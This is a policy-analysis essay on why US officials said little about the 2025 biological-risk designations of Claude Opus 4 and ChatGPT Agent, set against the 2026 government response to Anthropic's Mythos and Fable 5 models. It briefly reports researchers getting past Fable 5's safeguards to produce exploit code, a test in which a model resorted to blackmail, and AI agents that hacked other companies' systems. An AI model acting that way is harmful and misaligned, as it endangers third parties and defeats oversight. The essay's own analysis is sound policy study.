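On 30 July 2025, thirteen days after the release of ChatGPT Agent, Michael Kratsios of OSTP spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked him which CBRN risks interested the administration and how it meant to reduce them. Kratsios gave a much fuller answer than the one he gave the Senate six weeks later (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025).

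Kratsios said the government had "a very important responsibility to be evaluating these potential risks" and needed experts in the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies to do this. But he did not want such evaluations to become "the dominant driving force of our artificial intelligence strategy and policy". He accused the Biden administration of being "manically obsessed with existential risk".

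He then said that most people look only at the result of a test for biological danger and never ask "how in the world did they figure out it has bio risk?" As he described it, biologists sit in front of a model and try to get it to say something dangerous. He doubted that this method could scale or become an international standard, and he said that how to measure models is an open scientific question that CAISI should work on.

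Kratsios did not name Anthropic, OpenAI or any of their models, so his answer is not a public response to either designation. It is still the best evidence of how a senior official thought about such claims at the time. Someone who considers the methods unsettled could reasonably decline to endorse or dispute one company's result. His description left out the trials in which both companies had compared people working with and without a model, although those trials were small and OpenAI's found little difference.

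Two other remarks by Kratsios help to explain why nobody replied. He criticised European rules as driven by the precautionary principle, and both companies had presented their decisions as precautions. He also wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with the Food and Drug Administration covering medical diagnostics and the Transportation Department covering vehicles. Under that arrangement, a general-purpose chatbot that can discuss virology has no obvious regulator. But he had given federal experts the job of evaluating weapons risks, so by his own reasoning somebody in the government should have had an opinion on Claude Opus 4.

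He sounded more sceptical a year later, in a talk about which AI risks people had exaggerated, which the start-up investor Y Combinator (2026) posted in August 2026. According to two summaries, Summify's *Michael Kratsios* and MindStudio's *The White House's Real AI Fears*, he named cyberattacks and biological weapons as the main risks and thought the alarm about biology was overdone, but still wanted the government to build tests for biological risks.

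The summaries differ on which warnings he meant. Summify's dates the exaggeration to 2021 and 2022, largely before ChatGPT existed, while in MindStudio's he says that warnings have circulated since then without an attack. Only MindStudio's version would cover the 2025 designations. Even in that version, a few years without an attack prove little about a danger that Anthropic places among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", because most years would pass without an attack even if the warnings were right.

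### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, distrusted the people giving the warnings. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle*, he argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks replied on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Bloomberg, 14 October 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

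Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks explained his version on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose *David Sacks* (2025) dates the episode to 3 November. In the machine-made transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he argued that reporting requirements were a first step towards making companies seek federal permission before releasing a model. He said that two founders in a garage could not afford the staff that large companies use to win such approvals.

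Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single national standard and had opposed only one provision of the 2025 tax and spending bill, the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, because it did not think the country could wait for Congress. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers,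 so harming them "makes no sense for us".

Sacks had a point about incentives, since Anthropic did want new rules, and rules are easier to pass when the public is frightened. The exemption counts against his claim about start-ups, though he could reply that he was worried about later laws. Neither man discussed ASL-3. Amodei defended his company's politics, its business and the neutrality of its models, but did not mention biological weapons.

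Sacks and his associates were suspicious of Anthropic well before October. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of*, a hostile commentary on the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, describes an episode from shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4. The hosts reportedly linked Anthropic's warnings to its fundraising. The commentator also said they agreed several times that AI posed an existential risk. This is an opponent's paraphrase and does not identify the speakers, but it makes distrust a plausible motive for the silence that spring.

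Suspicion of Anthropic is a much weaker explanation for the silence about OpenAI. Axios described Amodei as conspicuously absent from White House technology events, an opportunity that rivals such as OpenAI had taken. If officials ignored Anthropic because they thought it was manipulating them, they should have paid more attention when OpenAI, a company they got on with, reported much the same danger eight weeks later.

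No statement by Sacks specifically about AI and biological weapons has come to light, apart from the Action Plan he signed, which warns of novel weapons risks. On the November podcast he dismissed some safety research as "contrived studies" with a "patina of pseudoscience", but his example was a test in which a model resorted to blackmail. He thought the biggest danger was "Orwellian AI" that distorts information for political ends. He came closest to biology when he said that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has taken up AI risk, had earlier made pandemics their big cause. That view might well have led him to discount a warning that combined AI with pandemics, though this is a guess about his reasoning.

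Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI until mid-2026, was less dismissive. In a July 2026 interview for the podcast Law, disrupted, he said the Biden administration had been wrong to focus only on existential risks. He denied that his colleagues were blind to the dangers and added that "behind closed doors, we had many conversations about how to handle that". His account somewhat supports the idea that officials dealt with AI risks privately. But Krishnan gave no dates, and he mentioned biological capabilities only in passing.

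### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Doubters had some supporting evidence in 2025. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post that researchers who ran a similar planning experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone. Anthropic also saw no sign of uplift in an eight-person laboratory pilot it ran in 2024. Both studies used models older than Claude Opus 4.

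The strongest evidence came too late to influence anyone in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, appeared on 18 February 2026. The trial's participants were still doing their laboratory work when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. The trial cannot explain why officials said nothing, but it helps in judging how much their silence mattered.

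Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. They included Claude Opus 4 but not ChatGPT Agent.

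Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied objectives but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

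The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results lean slightly the other way. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them.

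In an analysis they planned only after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 isn't directly comparable because it came from scores on written plans. But if written tests overstate how much models help, the effect should be smaller in the lab.

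This may be because the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the last week, participants with models found them less useful than they had in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

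The main result is weaker than it looks because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole project. They warned against treating their estimate as a worst case, since both models and users were improving.

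The trial therefore makes it less likely that the silence did immediate harm. If Claude Opus 4 without its classifiers gave most novices modest help at best, a federal statement in the summer of 2025 would probably not have stopped an attack. The result is much less reassuring about the models released since.

### The case for taking the warnings seriously

Anthropic argued that a contagious agent could do exceptional damage by spreading far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits had removed some of the old material obstacles. Unlike a website, a model could answer questions as they arise and sort good information from bad. Within a year, Claude had gone from below expert level to comfortably above it on a test of virology troubleshooting. Anthropic's argument did not depend on an attack being likely, and the company admitted that its own staff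 debated the size of the risk.

The usual reply is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Anthropic came to doubt this after its 2024 pilot, in which even the participants without a model did surprisingly well on basic protocols. The later trial partly supports both views. More than half the people without models learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected beginners to find hard, but very few in either group completed the entire central sequence of tasks.

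Anthropic also said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. This was almost certainly the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Forum and Sentinel Bio funded. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. AI companies helped pay for a study whose headline result made their products look less dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they sponsor research only to frighten people.

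Independent specialists were uncertain but did not dismiss the risk. More than 50 experts met in Washington on 12 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, for a discussion summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Several thought language models were making biological knowledge easier to use, while others stressed the importance of tacit skill and the unpredictability of experiments. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the event, but the federation advised policymakers against overconfidence in either direction.

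CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* went further and urged the government to prepare. CSIS analysts warned that screening based on lists of known agents would probably miss some agents designed with AI, and they wanted OSTP to plan a better system.

Some researchers think the argument about novices focuses on the wrong people. A biosecurity specialist told Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours that the field had fixated on beginners when the real danger came from people with intermediate skill. Such people know enough to use a model's advice and spot some of its mistakes, but still have a lot to gain from it. OpenAI's outside experts had leaned toward the same view about ChatGPT Agent. If that is right, a null result among beginners is weak evidence about the people who pose the most danger, and both companies had drawn their thresholds around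 the wrong group.

### Doubting a warning in public

An official who doubted the risk in 2025 therefore had a defensible position, but doubt alone was not a reason for silence. If officials believed that two leading companies were alarming the public about a risk that barely existed, they had good reason to say so. Kratsios complained that outsiders could not tell how anyone had found a biological risk, which was also a good argument for a CAISI report showing how its own scientists had looked for one.

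Sacks has readily criticized Anthropic in public. He answered Clark's essay almost at once, and Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that he repeated the charge of regulatory capture after leaving his White House post. He has also attacked Anthropic's research methods, complaining in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the company's researchers had reworked a prompt more than 200 times to make a model blackmail someone, and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

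A critic of the biological tests would have had material at least as good. Anthropic's planning trial was tiny, and the result fell below the company's own limit for acceptable risk. The system card was public from the day Claude Opus 4 came out, but no official appears to have used it to criticize the tests.

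## What the government did in 2026, and which explanations that supports

In April 2026 a White House adviser went on television to discuss the dangers of an Anthropic model, and in June the government forced two of the company's newer models offline. Anthropic had also made Claude Opus 4, one of the two models in the 2025 case, and President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Michael Kratsios of OSTP were all still in office. This makes 2026 a good comparison with 2025, but nearly everything officials did quickly in 2026 concerned hacking, and their work on biology was slower and more general.

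### April and May: Mythos and the testing agreements

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a Claude model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected users. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the cyber risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

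The meeting was private and the first reports relied on unnamed sources, but within a week the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported him as saying that Bessent had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers "to make sure that they were aware of them". No comparable remark by a named official about the danger of Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent has been found.

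On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) described a fear that hackers could use Mythos to breach the financial system and a hope that banks and agencies could use it to strengthen their defences first. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". When reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

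Anthropic had behaved much as it did in May 2025. It reported a dangerous capability in its own model and added restrictions before anyone required them. The main difference was that in 2025 it said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice make a weapon, whereas Mythos was finding real flaws that a bank's engineers could check themselves.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department disclosed in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some on unreleased models.

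CAISI had published only a few reports on named models by then, so it evidently publishes nothing about most of its tests. The lack of a public report on Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence that officials ignored the model. NIST also said that experts from several agencies give feedback on the tests through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. If the group did this in May 2025, specialists outside the Commerce Department may have seen the results for Opus 4. But NIST did not break the 40 evaluations down by date, model or subject. The announcement repeatedly mentions national security but never biology.

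Fortune (2026) called the administration's new interest in oversight a "head-spinning policy pirouette" and attributed it to concern about Mythos's hacking abilities. CAISI had also just changed directors. Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days.

### June: an order on hacking and a model withdrawn

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before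 sharing those models with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order created a government version of the designation, with a threshold and an official to decide when a model had crossed it. But the threshold covers only hacking, and biology appears nowhere in the text. A model that could guide a beginner through making a virus would not qualify unless it was also good at finding software flaws.

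The choice of agencies had the same emphasis. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, notes that CAISI has a mandate to test for biological risks but its parent agency, NIST, received only a consulting role. The Energy Department's laboratories, which have deep expertise in CBRN weapons, received no task in the order, though a national security memorandum that month gave the department several assignments, mostly on computing and data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this more cautious approach with the hands-off policy of 2025.

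On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak.

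According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Amazon's chief executive had taken the finding to White House officials, according to a PBS interview by Sy and Hudgins with Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal.

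The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported a different trigger, a suspicion that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Neither account is about biology. But Ramkumar listed bioweapons among the harms that Fable's safeguards were meant to prevent, so bioweapons may have been a secondary worry for officials.

David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the president, defended the restrictions. He said Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Eight months earlier, he had accused the company of fearmongering.

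The dispute ended quickly. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to powerful models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

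The episode weakens two possible excuses for the government's silence in 2025. The first is that officials had no means of acting. In June 2026 they acted without a new law by using export controls, which the Commerce Department had mostly applied to computer chips. The second is that the evidence about Opus 4 was too uncertain. Ramkumar said many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. If they were right, officials withdrew a model on evidence no stronger than the biological results they had ignored the year before.

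Federal testers had also spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, but the White House became alarmed only after the head of Amazon called. The testers either missed the technique or did not consider it serious. Federal scientists could likewise have tested Opus 4 thoroughly in 2025 without anyone in the White House hearing about it.

The government kept its attention on hacking in July, when it set up a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software flaws. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, announced the group, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

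### Biology in the second half of 2026

The administration's first major biological policy of the year covered laboratory research. On 20 July OSTP approved ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments. HHS, the health department, announced it on 28 July without mentioning AI.

One clause of the policy concerns AI. Nextgov/FCW's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes OSTP's promise to "convene an interagency group to monitor advancements" where AI and the life sciences meet. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research to design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". It applies once someone proposes to physically make or modify a dangerous agent.

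The clause assigned federal officials to track AI and biology together, which may have been nobody's job for much of 2025. But it only requires them to monitor, and the policy governs research rather than chatbots, so a company that released another model like Opus 4 the next day would have had no obligations under it.

The two companies wanted more than this. In June, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA.

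By August officials were also hearing more about biological risks in private. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing one anonymous source, reported a recent series of briefings on these risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. It also cited a Politico report that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top health official. Little is known about the initiative, but if Politico was right, the cybersecurity office, which had worked on hacking in the spring, was now helping with biology.

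OpenAI meanwhile gave selected American and allied government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. Its announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, mentioned ChatGPT Agent's designation and quoted a programme director at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory about working with the company. He discussed defences against biological threats but did not comment on the designation.

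In June, the government kept Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic tightened its safeguards against hacking. In August, after researchers complained that the biological safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, the company loosened them. The government is not known to have objected.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies should monitor their models for risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee should then check that the controls work.

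President Trump had now signed an accord that treats biological risk as something every leading developer should watch for. That matters most for a company like xAI, given its record with Grok 4. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He called the accord "almost like a constitution" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

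Raj Panjabi, President Biden's former biodefence adviser, objected that the accord lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes a night in 2023 when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, which the data did not show.

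He wants similar triggers for AI, each tied to a particular action. One would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used a model to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert. Another would be an order for a dangerous DNA sequence that an AI system had designed.

Panjabi's argument helps explain the government's silence in 2025. Officials had no agreed rule for how to respond to a designation, so each could reasonably have assumed that no response was required. But setting such rules was also the government's job, and an administration that took the risk seriously could have started on them in May 2025.

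On 5 November the White House issued the overdue screening policy. NTI has analysed its rules for federally funded buyers. The policy came closer than the year's other biological measures to addressing the companies' concern about novices. No official is known to have connected it with Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent.

### What each explanation predicted

The response to Mythos is evidence against the explanation that officials were content to let companies manage dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had restricted Mythos by itself, yet officials summoned the bankers and, in June, overruled the company's judgement of its own safeguards. It is more plausible that officials prefer to let companies regulate themselves until a particular danger frightens them, which would fit both the voluntary order and the accord. But something else, such as inattention or doubt, would have to explain why the biological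 warnings of 2025 did not frighten them.

CAISI's 40 evaluations somewhat support the explanation that officials handled the matter privately, since they show that the government tests far more than it publishes. There is less support for the idea that officials also made decisions in secret. Reporters learned of the bank meeting within days, and Anthropic announced the June directive on the day it arrived. These events suggest that serious federal action against an AI product is difficult to hide, although a quiet request in 2025 to change a biological safeguard could have stayed secret because it would have been much less newsworthy. By 2026, officials also had good reason to mention any earlier review of the designations, and none is known to have done so.

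If neglect explains the silence, officials should have paid attention only when something forced them to, and work on biology should have lagged for lack of people. The events of 2026 fit both predictions well. OSTP did not promise its group on AI and biology until fourteen months after Anthropic's announcement, and the White House did not issue the screening policy until November 2026. The same president also took a leading American product off the market for more than two weeks, which counts against the idea that officials were simply too committed to AI's economic promise to discuss its dangers. Inattention and a lack of staff therefore explain more of the silence than the administration's ideology does.

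If officials had stayed silent because they saw nothing that called for a reply, we would expect them to respond once a danger was plain. Their response to Mythos fits this well, and so does their continued vagueness about biology, where the evidence remained ambiguous. The June restrictions fit less well, because Amazon's demonstration was modest. Defenders of the government could reasonably answer that everyone already knew what Mythos could do, so even a small hole in the safeguards around the same model mattered. But officials were still acting on a possible danger before anyone had proved it, which they had not done for biology.

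### Why officials acted in 2026

Stronger models are part of the reason. Ramkumar said the release of Mythos "changed all of those conversations" about regulation. But models were also getting better at biology. In August, the journal Science published work in which researchers used AI to engineer viruses that infect bacteria. That work drew no reaction comparable to the one Mythos did, so greater capability cannot be the whole explanation.

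The kind of danger probably mattered more. Hacking threatens specific banks, hospitals and federal agencies that officials can warn, and engineers can fix a flaw once they know about it. The Treasury and the NSA already had staff protecting such systems, but The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out that no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. A would-be biological attacker also still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

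Horizon attributes the current choice of lead agencies to AI's effect on hacking in particular. It reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many others doubt it.

A political quarrel with the Defense Department may have made officials quicker to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. Earlier in 2026, the department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The quarrel also doesn't explain the April meeting, which was about protecting banks.

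Public opinion is a better explanation for the accord. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

Staff changes explain little of the reaction to Mythos, because Bessent, Wiles, Lutnick and Kratsios had all held their posts in 2025. Sacks's departure removed a prominent sceptic from the daily work, but Horizon notes that he reportedly still delayed the June order. The bigger change was in which officials got involved, since the Treasury had played no major part in AI policy before Mythos. The White House made its new biology appointments in July, so they may have contributed to the steps on biology that followed.

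### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much silence alone can tell us, and are not estimates. The four explanations start out equally likely. The calculation multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance that officials would have stayed silent if it were true, then rescales the results to total 100%. It then does the same for the missed deadline for the screening policy.

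| Explanation | Starting odds | Chance of silence | Odds after silence | Chance of missed deadline | Odds after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with self-government | 25% | 0.9 | 25% | 0.3 | 17% |
| Handled privately | 25% | 0.8 | 22% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Neglected | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.8 | 48% |
| Nothing called for a reply | 25% | 0.95 | 26% | 0.4 | 24% |

(Rounding keeps the last few points from adding up.)

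The silence hardly changes the odds of the four explanations because it is likely under all of them. It is slightly less likely if officials handled the matter privately, since they would have had something to disclose. The missed deadline helps much more in telling the explanations apart. An understaffed White House would quite probably miss it, while officials working seriously on biological risk behind the scenes should have been more likely to meet it.

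The result depends on the inputs. Governments miss deadlines for many ordinary reasons, so someone might prefer chances of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The final probabilities would then be about 21%, 19%, 33% and 28%, with neglect only slightly ahead. Changing the starting probabilities matters less. If private handling began at 40% and the others at 20% each, the original chances would still leave neglect at 44% and private handling at 18%. With those chances, the two would end up equally likely only if a reader started out thinking private handling nearly five times as likely as neglect.

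The reaction to Mythos can be added in the same way. Suppose the probability of such a fast response was 0.2 if officials had been content with self-government, 0.5 if they had either handled the matter privately or neglected it, and 0.7 if they had previously seen nothing that needed a response. The probabilities in the last column of the table would then become about 7%, 10%, 49% and 34%. On these numbers, the events of 2026 mostly make the first explanation less likely and the fourth more likely, while neglect stays about as likely as before.

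This method has two problems. It treats each piece of evidence as independent, although the same staff shortage could have caused both the missed deadline and the slow work on biology in 2026. It also assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but several could be true at once in different government offices. CAISI's scientists may have tested Opus 4 in private while Kratsios doubted the methods behind such tests. At the same time, Lutnick may have been happy with voluntary arrangements, and Parker's small biosecurity team may have wanted to respond but lacked the people.

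### Records that could settle the question

A few documents would be worth more than any further argument about the silence:

- Anthropic's notice to the government that Opus 4 would launch under ASL-3, if it sent one. The notice alone would prove only that somebody knew. A record of who forwarded it, and what they wrote, would show whether it reached anyone with the authority to respond.
- CAISI's reports on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, with their dates and distribution lists. If the scientists found little biological risk, officials had a good reason to say nothing. If they found a serious risk and told the White House, either private handling or neglect becomes more likely, depending on what happened next.
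- The TRAINS Taskforce's minutes from May to September 2025, which might show whether biologists from other agencies discussed either model.
- OpenAI's slides from its 2025 briefing of the administration, and the list of people who attended.
- White House memos about the designations, above all any memo that recommended saying nothing and gave a reason. Drafts of the AI Action Plan would also help if someone had removed a reference to either company's announcement.
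- OSTP's correspondence about the screening deadline, which could show whether the delay came from a lack of staff or from objections to the policy itself.

Commerce Department records will be easier to get than National Security Council records, which are likely to stay closed for years. The Freedom of Information Act covers the Commerce Department, although agencies can withhold a company's confidential business information.

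Congress could learn much of this sooner by questioning Kratsios and Parker. Kratsios was the only witness listed for a House hearing on 14 January 2026, and the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) set out to examine the president's AI strategy. Members could call him back and ask under oath when he first heard of each designation, who advised him about it, and whether anyone proposed a public response. They could ask Parker the same questions, and he may be freer to answer because he left the government in July 2025. If neither man remembered any conversation about Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent, that would be strong evidence that neglect explains the silence.
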